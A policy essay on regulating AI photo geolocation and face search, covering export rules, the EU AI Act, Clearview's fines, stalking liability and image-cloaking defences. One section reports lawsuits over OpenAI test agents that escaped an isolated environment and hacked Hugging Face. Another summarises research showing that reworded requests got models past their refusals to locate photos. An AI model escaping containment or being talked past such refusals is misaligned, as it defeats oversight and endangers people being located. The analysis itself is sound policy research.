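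Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed. As of December 2026, the American list has no entry specifically for advanced model weights, but a developer that sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer must still check who the customer is and what it plans to do.

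The November rule does cover remote use of chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The bureau could write this rule without deciding whether renting a computer is an export, because the chips cross a border. A police force that uses one rented server to locate photos would be far below the threshold.

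American export regulations don't cover software that its maker has published for anyone to obtain, so even a company on the Entity List can download a published open-weight model. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exception for Fable 5 because so many people had access to it. The exception fits open weights much better, since nobody outside Anthropic had received Fable's files.

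A government could try to require a licence to publish model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. An American system would have little power over a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI.

### A licence for a geolocation tool

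Suppose a German company sells a tool like Raven that matches photos to addresses. A foreign police force wants to install the tool on its own servers. Its officers already use a general-purpose model to work out where photos were taken. The tool isn't on the EU list. While checking the customer, the company learns that the force plans to find people who appeared in pictures of a demonstration. It tells the licensing authority, which classes the tool as a cyber-surveillance item and requires a licence for the export. The company then argues that refusing the licence would be pointless, because the force already has a substitute.

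The authority can test this with the subtraction from the previous section. Suppose the force has 2,000 photos and a model that never refuses. The general model's scores below come from Shi and colleagues' test at the two longer distances and from Jiang and colleagues' street scenes at 100 metres. The specialist tool's scores are invented.

| Distance from the true place | Specialist tool | General-purpose model | Extra photos located if the authority grants the licence |
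|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 30%, or 600 photos | 0.4%, or 8 photos | 592 |
| 1 km | 50%, or 1,000 photos | 25.7%, or 514 photos | 486 |
| 25 km | 65%, or 1,300 photos | 58.5%, or 1,170 photos | 130 |

The authority should refuse because the police want to find people's homes, and the general model is a poor substitute for that. The company would have a fair point if the police wanted to know which city each photo came from. The different photo sets make the exact numbers unreliable, but the gap between 8 and 600 is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

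If a vendor outside the EU offered an equally good tool, refusing would protect the demonstrators much less. It could still be the right decision, because Article 5 concerns the intended use, and that use is no less repressive if a competitor is willing to supply the tool.

The result could change if the force wanted the tool for a different purpose, such as finding children shown in abuse images. The authority might then grant the licence on condition that officers use individual accounts, enter a case number for each search and let the company audit the log. The general model already on the officers' computers may come with no such conditions, so granting the licence could protect the public better than refusing it.

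The same sale from Boston would probably need no licence. Photo geolocation software doesn't fit the 2020 geospatial entry, so the vendor would mainly have to check for embargoes, prohibited uses and whether the buyer is on the Entity List. The bureau could still send the vendor a letter like Anthropic's. If the vendor kept the software on its own servers and let the police log in, it could reply that it was selling a service and exporting nothing.

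## Assigning responsibility

Export rules rarely help a victim whose stalker lives in the same country. She needs a law that applies to the stalker or to a company whose tool he used. Regulators in Europe and America have some power over companies that keep an index of faces. They have much less power over the developer of a general-purpose model that works out where a photo was taken, because the model keeps no index and needs no biometric data.

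### One stalker and four tools

Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and moves to another part of the city. She posts a photo taken from her new balcony. Her former partner uses it to find the building and waits outside. He could have used any of four tools:

- a specialist tool such as Raven, through a login that a friend in the police gave him
- a closed general-purpose model, through an ordinary paid account
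- an app that a small company built on that model and advertises as a way to find out where any photo was taken
- an open-weight model on his own computer.

He is guilty of stalking whichever tool he uses, so the table covers only the others involved.

| Tool | Who could have foreseen it | Who could have stopped it | Whom the law can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist tool, leaked login | The vendor and the police force | Both, by securing logins and checking searches | The officer, the force and the vendor |
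| Closed general model | The developer, though probably not for this user | The developer, by refusing or naming only the city | The developer, if it broke a legal duty |
| App built on the model | The app company, and to a lesser extent the developer | Either company | The app company, if it still exists; perhaps the developer |
| Open-weight model | The developer, before release | Nobody after release | Probably nobody else |

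The leaked login would leave the best evidence. If the vendor logs searches, it can tell which account looked up the balcony and when, and the police force knows whose account that is. The vendor and the police force could both have foreseen the leak, since an Indiana officer had misused Clearview and a fire marshal had run a search for the New York police. The vendor could also have required a code from the officer's phone at each login, so that a borrowed password wouldn't work without the officer's help every time.

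The closed model's developer knew that some people would use the model to stalk others. Anthropic has measured how well its models locate photos, and OpenAI presented the ability as a benefit when it released o3. But a photo of a balcony with the question "Where is this?" gave no warning that this user was a stalker. If he had written that his ex was hiding from him, the developer would have found it much harder to justify the model's answer.

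The app company chose what its product was for and how to advertise it, so it had more reason than the model's developer to think about stalkers. The developer receives all users' requests through the app company's account and may never learn who typed them, although it can cut off the whole app. The victim might still prefer to sue the developer, because a small company can close or run out of money.

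If the stalker had rented the open-weight model from a hosting company, the host would be in much the same position as the developer of a closed model.

The woman may never find out which tool he used. If it was an open-weight model, the only record of the search is on his own computer. Even if she does find out, the tool may have given him only a neighbourhood, and he may have walked its streets until he recognised the balcony. The company that made the tool could then argue that he would have found her anyway, for instance by asking a mutual friend.

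### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* deny that exemption to criminals, so the stalker might count as a deployer. That would make little difference, since none of the Act's duties on deployers forbids working out where a photo was taken.

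The Act does more about face recognition. Its Article 5 (not the Article 5 on exports) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One example in the guidelines is a company that scrapes faces and their web addresses from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo. The description fits Clearview, though the guidelines don't name it. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned practices.

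The word "untargeted" narrows the ban considerably. The European Commission considers a tool targeted if it takes one person's picture and searches the internet for the same face, and doubts that the results would form a database. A general-purpose agent that browses the web for one stranger's face is therefore probably outside the ban. Someone who saves the 500 portraits on a company's staff page is probably outside it too, because they have chosen a defined group in advance. But a company can't avoid the ban by building a general index one group at a time, because the Commission looks at the end result.

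The ban may also leave a gap for old databases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban covers creating or expanding a database but doesn't seem to cover police use of an existing one. The gap is smaller than it looks for PimEyes or Clearview, because an index that nobody updates gets worse as people age and post new pictures, and updating it by untargeted scraping breaks the ban.

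None of this applies to a general-purpose model without an index. The ban also does not cover collecting images of faces to train a model, as long as nobody uses the collection to identify people. The Commission expects a provider's terms to forbid using its model to write a face scraper. It also expects the provider to act on misuse it learns about, but not to monitor everything its customers do.

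Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from much of the documentation unless their model is among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A risk is systemic if it can spread widely, so one man finding a stranger's home from a balcony photo would not count, but a model that let thousands of people do this might.

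According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which covers face search. A company that turned a chatbot into a face search service would therefore have to manage its risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Turning the same chatbot into the balcony app would normally bring none of these duties, because locating photos isn't on the list, but selling the app to police for profiling suspects could change that.

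The original developer is then no longer responsible for the new system as its provider. It must still give the new provider documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A usage policy may therefore free a developer from having to help, which gives it a reason to forbid face search whether or not it enforces the ban.

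The AI Act also requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how an open-weight developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its files. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that operators must anticipate when a modification will bring new duties. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidelines on this.

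The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but left the scraping ban and the dates for general-purpose models alone.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
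| High-risk duties, including Article 25, for listed uses such as face search | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, noted before the change took effect that the AI Office's role would start on time. As of December 2026, a company that turns a chatbot into a face search service doesn't yet have Article 25 duties. Most high-risk systems already on sale in December 2027 will also be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

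The new ban on sexual images divides responsibility between providers and deployers more precisely than anything else in the Act. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes them a reasonably foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce them. The European Union also considers how a provider released its system, including whether the release was open source, when judging how the provider should correct misuse.

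The Act has no such rule for locating people. Under a similar test, the developer of the closed model would have to show reasonable safeguards, because finding a neighbourhood from a photo is foreseeable and repeatable.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

European regulators have fined Clearview roughly €100 million under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom, and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that the company hadn't paid any of it. Italy and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in September 2024. Greece's fine was the largest its regulator had ever given a private company. Fortune (2024) reported that France fined Clearview again in 2023 for failing to pay the first fine.

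Regulators have had trouble collecting fines from Clearview because it has no office in the EU. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company didn't contest most of the decisions and appealed only in Britain. In October 2025 that case was due to return to a lower tribunal after a ruling on whether British law applied to Clearview.

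European authorities and campaigners have therefore turned to Clearview AI's managers. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, announced a criminal complaint in October 2025. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) described the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have struggled. The case would affect Clearview's executives mainly if they travelled to Europe.

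The same difficulty could arise with a foreign open-weight developer that has no office or revenue in Europe. The large American developers are easier to fine, since they have European customers and staff.

Illinois did better with a narrower law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to tell people in writing and get their consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry. Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award against a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

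Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) came from a suit under this law. The company agreed to stop selling to most private customers nationwide and not to sell to the police in Illinois for five years. A federal judge approved the settlement of a separate class action in March 2025. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the people in its database received a claim to 23% of the company, which was worth about $52 million at the time and will gain value if Clearview grows.

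These laws reach a general-purpose model to different degrees:

| Legal basis | Needs a face index? | Does it help the woman with the balcony? |
|---|---|---|
| EU scraping ban | Yes | No |
| Illinois law | No, but it needs a scan of someone's face geometry | No, the photo shows no face |
| ACLU settlement | It binds only Clearview | No |
| GDPR | No | Possibly, if the developer could link the location to her |

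The Illinois law could apply when a model identifies people by their faces. A multimodal model turns a whole picture into numbers, including any face in it, and a court could find that using those numbers to compare two people involves a scan of face geometry. Courts don't seem to have settled this.

The GDPR is the widest of the four because a person's address is personal data. But a developer that receives a photo of an empty balcony doesn't know whose home it is. The woman's case would be stronger if her former partner had typed her name.

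### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which agents the company was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large.

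Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

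OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it weakens any argument that nobody could have expected the problem.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 or so incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would be only about $200,000 for each defendant. The state's other demands could cost far more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones.

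Parts of this argument would also apply to a stalker who misuses a model. A developer's own tests and warnings are evidence of what it knew, so a published test of how well a model identifies where photos were taken could help a victim's lawyer. An unwelcome side effect is that a company that never tests its model for stalking has less to disclose.

The claim about deceiving the public also applies to general-purpose models if the developer made a promise. In 2025 OpenAI promised safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, but not against finding their homes, so the woman in the example would have little basis for this claim.

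The point about control doesn't apply to the stalking case. OpenAI's agents acted in the company's own test, and no outsider decided to attack Hugging Face. But the stalker made his own decision to find the woman, and American courts often find that a third person's crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable enough. California is also suing on behalf of the public and can ask for penalties without linking each one to an injured person, while the woman would have to prove that the model's answer helped her stalker find her.

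Other suits concern situations closer to misuse by users. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), its claims include negligence, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that seven families of people killed in a mass shooting in British Columbia had also sued, alleging that the killer had troubling interactions with ChatGPT beforehand.

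The closest case is a California suit from April 2026, which Bloomberg Government describes in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous and that the chatbot fed his delusions, which is different from finding an address. Its argument for foreseeability rests on OpenAI's knowledge of a particular user, which the woman with the balcony probably could not show. If the woman in the California case wins on that point, developers will have a strong reason to act on warnings about individual accounts.

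### Who should answer for the harm

One view puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which is often the model's developer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties among developers, companies that adapt or build on their models, and deployers, based partly on control, foreseeability and benefit. The European Commission similarly expects each company in the chain to take the measures it is best placed to take. A closed model's developer can change how the model responds in every conversation about balconies, and it earns money from those conversations.

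The developer can't tell a stalker from other users, so a filter strict enough to stop him would block many more innocent people than stalkers. A developer that had to pay for every stalking case would probably refuse far too much and read its users' conversations more closely, and some stalkers would switch to an open-weight model anyway.

This is a good argument against making developers pay whenever something goes wrong, but a weaker one against requiring reasonable care. A developer could tell users only which city a person lives in and respond to reports about particular users. If it did both and a stalker still used the model to find someone, it wouldn't have been negligent. The requirement would do little for open-weight models, because the only decision left to judge is whether to publish them.

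Others would blame the user alone. The stalker intended the harm and knew who the woman was, and nobody sues the publisher of a street map that helped a burglar. But prosecution usually comes after he has found her. A man who has already ignored a court order may not fear another charge, and he may have no money to compensate her.

Defenders of this view can answer that the same is true of most violent crime, and that companies don't exist to compensate its victims. This is fair when the company had no warning. When it did, the comparison with a street map fails, because a chatbot company can read its users' questions and a map publisher doesn't see a burglar's. A court can also hold a company liable for its own share even if the stalker is chiefly responsible.

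Responsibility could also lie with whoever holds the data. This answer is most convincing for face search, which can't put a name to a face without an index. The Harvard students' glasses could not identify Joseph Cox after his photos were removed from a single collection. The answer also fits the leaked Raven login, since Raven seems to need property listings to match rooms to addresses, and listing sites could take down interior photos once a home has been sold.

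The argument fits general-purpose models badly. A model learns what a coastal Californian town looks like from millions of ordinary web pages, so no single party holds that data. The most useful piece of data in the example is the woman's own photo, and extending the argument to it would mean blaming her for posting it. The argument works better if limited to searches that require an index, such as naming a stranger or finding a particular house.

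If a stalker uses a tool to find someone's name, responsibility should fall first on the stalker and then on the company that holds the index. If the tool reveals the person's neighbourhood instead, the app company should be held responsible before the model's developer, because the app company chose the purpose. If the stalker runs an open-weight model at home, the law can hold almost no one else responsible.

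### Whether the specialist vendor's duty shrinks

A specialist vendor could argue that it no longer needs to vet customers, because a stalker it rejects can use a general model instead. The residual effect partly supports this argument for finding a neighbourhood, but hardly supports it for finding a house.

In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand gave American negligence law a rough formula for such questions. A party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. When a substitute exists, the relevant probability is the amount by which the precaution still reduces the chance of harm.

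Suppose vetting costs a vendor $200,000 a year and turns away 100 stalkers. A court would value the harm from each successful stalking at $500,000, and the tool succeeds half the time.

| What rejected stalkers can use instead | Residual effect | Stalkings prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 points | 50 | $25 million |
| An open-weight model that succeeds 16.7% of the time | 33.3 points | about 33 | about $16.7 million |
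| A model that succeeds 49% of the time | 1 point | 1 | $500,000 |

Vetting is worth its cost in every row, and remains so unless the residual effect falls below 0.4 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 50 million). The figures are invented, but any cheap precaution against a serious harm gives a similar result. A vendor can therefore still have a duty to vet when a good substitute exists, though the damage a court could attribute to a breach of that duty shrinks before the duty disappears.

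The vendor also has duties that apply whether or not substitutes exist. Clearview accepted limits on sales to private customers in 2022, when PimEyes was already open to the public, and those limits still bind it. A vendor can mislead the public by claiming to sell only to verified agencies without checking them.

The argument that the stalker could have used a general-purpose model instead is weakest in the case of the leaked login, because the stalker did use the vendor's tool. The availability of a substitute doesn't excuse the vendor for its part. A court might consider the alternatives when setting damages, but the vendor would still have to explain why someone else's password worked.

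## Choosing what to regulate

When a general-purpose model matches a specialist tool, a regulator can keep the specialist's restriction, drop it, extend it to general models, restrict the data behind the tool, punish harmful uses, or help people protect themselves. It can also combine these options. Regulators can no longer realistically stop people from learning which town a photo shows, so rules on geolocation should concentrate on tools that find addresses. For face search, a rule on the index of face images would probably be the most effective.

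| Option | Works only if | Geolocation | Face search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the specialist's restriction | Excluded users have no substitute good enough to do the harm | Worth keeping for addresses, hardly for towns | Worth keeping, although PimEyes weakens it |
| Drop it | A substitute is already as accurate, quick and easy to use | Reasonable for town-level answers | Not reasonable |
| Extend it to general models | A company controls every good model and can recognise a harmful request | Fails, since good open-weight models exist and most requests look alike | Cheap, but adds little while models compare faces badly |
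| Restrict the data or index | The task needs a collection that few people hold and the law can reach | Only for matching rooms and streets to addresses | The best fit, if regulators can reach foreign companies |
| Punish harmful use | Victims find out and police can trace the search | Covers every tool, but usually after the harm | The same, and easier where a company logs searches |
| Help people adapt | People know the danger and can act before someone looks for them | Helps with new photos | Opt-outs help where they exist, but nobody can change their face |

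### Keeping, narrowing or dropping a restriction

A restriction can cover only some of a tool's answers. Raven gives an address when it can and a rough area when it can't, and general models already provide the rough area. Graylark could therefore offer the public a version that names only the city, while still vetting customers who want addresses.

That version would have to be much vaguer than the old free site, which usually narrowed a photo down to a few square miles. General models get about that close at most a quarter of the time. With good prompts, Gemini 3 Flash gets within 25 km more than half the time, but a circle of that radius covers about 760 square miles. Reopening the old site would still give a stalker a level of precision that free models often can't match.

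A vendor that stops vetting users can still require accounts and log searches. For a rough tool, this may be better than turning people away, because some of them would switch to an open-weight model and leave no record.

Regulators should act against PimEyes rather than lift the restriction on Clearview. Clearview could argue that its restriction is pointless while PimEyes serves anyone with $30, and its complaint about unequal treatment is fair. But opening Clearview to the public would expose people whom PimEyes doesn't cover.

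### Extending the restriction to general models

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, describes five safeguards that developers use against chemical, biological and cyber misuse: filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring its use, controlling access and testing it before release.

Filtering training data makes sense when the dangerous knowledge is in a small number of technical documents. But geolocation relies on knowledge of what shop signs, plants and road markings look like around the world, and removing all of that would make a model much worse at helping tourists and describing pictures.

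Refusals are unreliable. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that o3 did worse with an elaborate two-stage prompt than with a plain question about where a photo was taken, largely because it refused the elaborate prompt more often. An ordinary stalker would ask the plain question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request could get both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer every time.

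Monitoring is more promising, at least for hosted models. A company can't infer a user's purpose from one balcony photo, but an account that uploads 200 pictures of the same woman is suspicious. A rule could require developers to look for that pattern and act on reports from victims. The rule wouldn't affect open-weight models, so it would mostly stop people who don't know how to run them.

Extending the restriction on face identification to general-purpose models would affect ordinary users little. A rule against hosted agents operating face search engines for their users, which Anthropic already has, would be more useful. A developer can recognise a visit to PimEyes much more easily than it can recognise that someone is asking about a street in order to stalk a person.

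### Restricting the data or the index

A rule on face indexes would affect everyone who depends on one, including police forces, stalkers, AI agents and people wearing smart glasses, whichever model processes the results. The rule would work only if few companies hold large indexes and regulators can reach those companies.

Clearview's unpaid European fines show how hard the second condition is to meet. PimEyes may be easier to pressure than Clearview because it sells subscriptions to the public. A government could order payment companies to stop handling those subscriptions or search engines to stop listing the site, whereas Clearview can sell to an American police force without relying on either. Such orders would reduce casual use but leave the index in place, and a determined user could probably still pay some other way.

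An index rule won't stop someone from saving the 500 portraits on a company's staff page. Extending the rule to small collections would also regulate family albums and school yearbooks. A size threshold, or a rule limited to services that search strangers' faces, would affect fewer harmless collections.

A general model can name the town where a photo was taken without searching an index, so there is no index to regulate. To limit searches for addresses, property listings are the obvious target. A listing site could block bulk downloads of interior photos, and a regulator could require vendors to delete copies they already hold. Street images are a worse target because mapmakers and many others use the same public collections.

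### Punishing the use

A law against locating someone in order to stalk them applies whether the stalker uses Raven, ChatGPT or a paper map, so it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. It also doesn't stop a hiker from working out where a holiday photo was taken. Police and courts already have stalking laws, so they mainly lack evidence.

Police can look for that evidence in a vendor's log or a hosted model's chat history, but an open-weight model leaves neither. Punishment also tends to come after the stalker has found his victim.

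Punishment probably works better against organisations. A company that sells a face search service has customers, staff and invoices, and a police force has supervisors who can audit searches. The prospect of losing a job is also more likely to deter an officer than a violent former partner.

### For and against capability-specific governance

Most of these options require deciding how to define what the law covers. One approach, capability-specific governance, ties the rules to one named ability.

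The main advantage of regulating a specific use, such as face search, is that the rule has a clear target. A company can tell whether it runs a service that compares a stranger's face with a stored collection, but it is much harder to say whether a chatbot poses an unacceptable risk to privacy. A rule about face search also has little effect on people who use the same chatbot to write letters, while a rule about powerful models in general would burden them too.

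A rule can be effective when the ability it restricts depends on something scarce. A government that removed the large public face indexes would make strangers much harder to identify, however good general models became. It could not restrict naming towns from photos in the same way, because that ability doesn't depend on a scarce resource.

One argument against regulating from a list of abilities is that general models can acquire an ability before regulators or developers notice it. Users drew attention to o3's skill at working out where photos were taken, and an earlier model probably had much of that skill already. A regulator that waits for an ability to appear on a list will often act too late, and the developer may too.

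Lists also go out of date because technology changes how a task is done, as the American export rule on satellite imagery software showed.

A rule can avoid this problem by describing the result instead of the method, but then it can cover too much. A law against "comparing faces to identify a stranger" wouldn't apply to Meta's assistant, which apparently named Kalie Robins's daughters from relatives' posts without comparing faces. A law against "identifying a stranger from a picture" by any means would cover the assistant, but also a newspaper's picture desk. Lawmakers would need exceptions for journalism, accessibility and people who have agreed to be identified, and every exception would make it less clear what the law forbids.

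On balance, capability-specific rules suit face search and services that match photos to home addresses. They don't suit town-level geolocation, where a rule would inconvenience law-abiding users without affecting downloaded models. Developers could reduce late discovery of sensitive abilities by testing each new model for a short list of them before release and publishing the scores, but the list would miss abilities nobody had thought of.

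### Limiting spread or building resilience

These choices reflect a wider disagreement about whether governments should try to keep dangerous abilities from spreading or prepare for a world in which everyone has them. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued for preparing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal to keep catastrophic AI out of malicious hands by tracking chips, guarding model files and building in safeguards.

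Toner argues that a government can hope to control the most advanced models, but not a fixed level of ability. Training the best model in the world takes enormous computing clusters and costs more each year, while the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. She compares controlling a fixed ability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land and the controls become both more intrusive and less effective.

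Toner concludes that restricting an ability mainly delays its spread. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a new ability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments should use this time to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security before attackers get better tools. She supports short delays and better forecasting because both lengthen the buffer, but she rejects trying to hold an ability back permanently.

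Geolocation fits this pattern well. In Wu and colleagues' tests, o3 placed 46.9% of photos in the right city when asked directly. GeoVista, an open-weight model from later in 2025 that can run on a good gaming computer, placed 35.2%. GeoVista had web search and a zoom tool, so the gap in underlying ability is larger than the gap between those scores. Still, a person at home can now do a good part of what surprised people in April 2025, and a government could prevent this only by controlling what people run on their own computers.

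Toner's argument fits face search less well. Software for comparing faces has become cheap, as the argument implies, but a large index of faces is still expensive and legally risky to assemble. A restriction on indexes could therefore remain effective much longer than one on algorithms.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In November 2026 they announced a new research organisation, STABL, based on the view that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can change. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences beyond training models to behave well and limiting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central.

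They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so they disagree with supporters of restriction less than it seems. They object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself. Toner likewise reports that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two.

The slow pace of institutions is also a problem for the resilience argument. If hospitals and courts take years to adopt AI, police forces, shelters and photo-sharing sites may take years to adapt to it, while a stalker can learn to use a chatbot in an evening. Work on resilience therefore has to start before the ability is common, and it is too late for that in geolocation.

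Toner was writing about attacks on power grids and engineered diseases, where one success could kill thousands of people. Partial protection is worth more against stalking, which harms one person at a time, than against biological attacks, where stopping eight in ten may still allow a disaster. This makes adaptation a better policy for photo geolocation than for the dangers she had in mind, provided that people have practical ways to protect themselves.

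### Hiding the location in a photo

Removing GPS data from photos is the oldest protection, and Wu and colleagues note that large platforms and phone systems have begun doing it by default. It doesn't help against a model that works out the location from the picture itself. Two research teams have tried altering pictures so that models get the location wrong.

Wu and colleagues built GeoCloak around the observation that the most revealing clue in a photo is often small. In one photo, a floor sign in Khmer script is enough to place the scene in Cambodia. GeoCloak uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to list such clues and guess the location. It then edits the image and guesses again, for up to 20 rounds, until the model no longer identifies the right country. A separate check rejects any edit that alters the main subject or changes the picture too much.

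GeoCloak makes small, misleading edits to the background. In one example, it replaced an American highway sign with a Canadian one, and the guessed location moved from Southfield, Michigan, to Windsor, Ontario. In another, it added a small cactus to some rocks in Namibia, and the guess moved to Arizona. If such edits aren't enough, GeoCloak can add faint noise that people barely notice but that confuses image-recognition software.

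The team tested GeoCloak with 11 combinations of models and methods, after excluding photos of famous landmarks. On average, the share of photos placed in the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. Editing accounted for most of the drop. On the Im2GPS3k photos, the share fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone, 15.4% with noise alone and 4.0% with both.

In their main method, Wang and colleagues use an image generator to redraw the photo with faint changes throughout, rather than visible edits, so that GeoCLIP associates it with a distant place. They then show the redrawn photo to commercial models, hoping it misleads them too. The table gives their results for everyday photos of people in private places.

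| Model | Within 1 km, original | Within 1 km, protected | Within 25 km, original | Within 25 km, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 18.2% |

This hides the neighbourhood well but does a poor job of hiding the city. It could help someone whose former partner already knows which city they live in. It would do much less for someone who has moved to another city to get away from a former partner, because Gemini would still place their photos within 25 km of the right location nearly half the time. GeoCloak is the better choice for that person, although the two teams used different photos.

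Attackers can partly counter both methods. When Wu and colleagues told models that a photo might have been altered and to ignore suspicious clues, the success rate on protected photos rose from 11.1% to 15.9%, compared with 43.4% on untouched photos with the plain question. Training a small open model on protected photos raised its score from 6.4% to 11.3%, compared with 24.5% on the originals.

Wang and colleagues' faint changes were more fragile. They took a set of photos that models found especially easy to locate and ran the protected versions through software that cleans up such changes. Claude Opus 4.5 placed none of the protected photos within 1 km before cleaning and 13.3% after. It placed 20% of unprotected photos that had been cleaned the same way, so most of the protection at that distance was gone. GPT-5 recovered less, from 0% to 3.3%.

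Neither team tested a model from late 2026. GeoCloak held up reasonably well against newer models than the one it was built on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, placed 51.3% of the original photos in the right city but only 13.8% of the protected ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had placed 9.5% of the protected photos correctly, so the protection may not hold up as well against later models. Someone who saves a protected photo today can also try it on future models, and the owner can't update that copy.

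The practical limits may matter more than these scores. GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and costs a median of 32 cents per photo, so protecting 500 old pictures would take nearly three days and cost about $160. Wang and colleagues' method takes about two minutes per photo on a powerful gaming graphics card. GeoCloak also requires the photo's true location, so a woman in hiding would have to send it to an AI company along with the photo. Wu and colleagues built a version from open-weight models that avoids this, but 7.4% of the Im2GPS3k photos it altered could still be traced to the right city, compared with 4.0% for the main version.

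Several photos also reveal a location more precisely than one. Wang and colleagues gave models sets of three unprotected photos taken near each other and combined the answers. The average error fell to as little as 5 km, and up to a third of the answers were within 1 km. Their protection method still increased the error, but a person who forgets to protect one picture in a post could undo much of the benefit.

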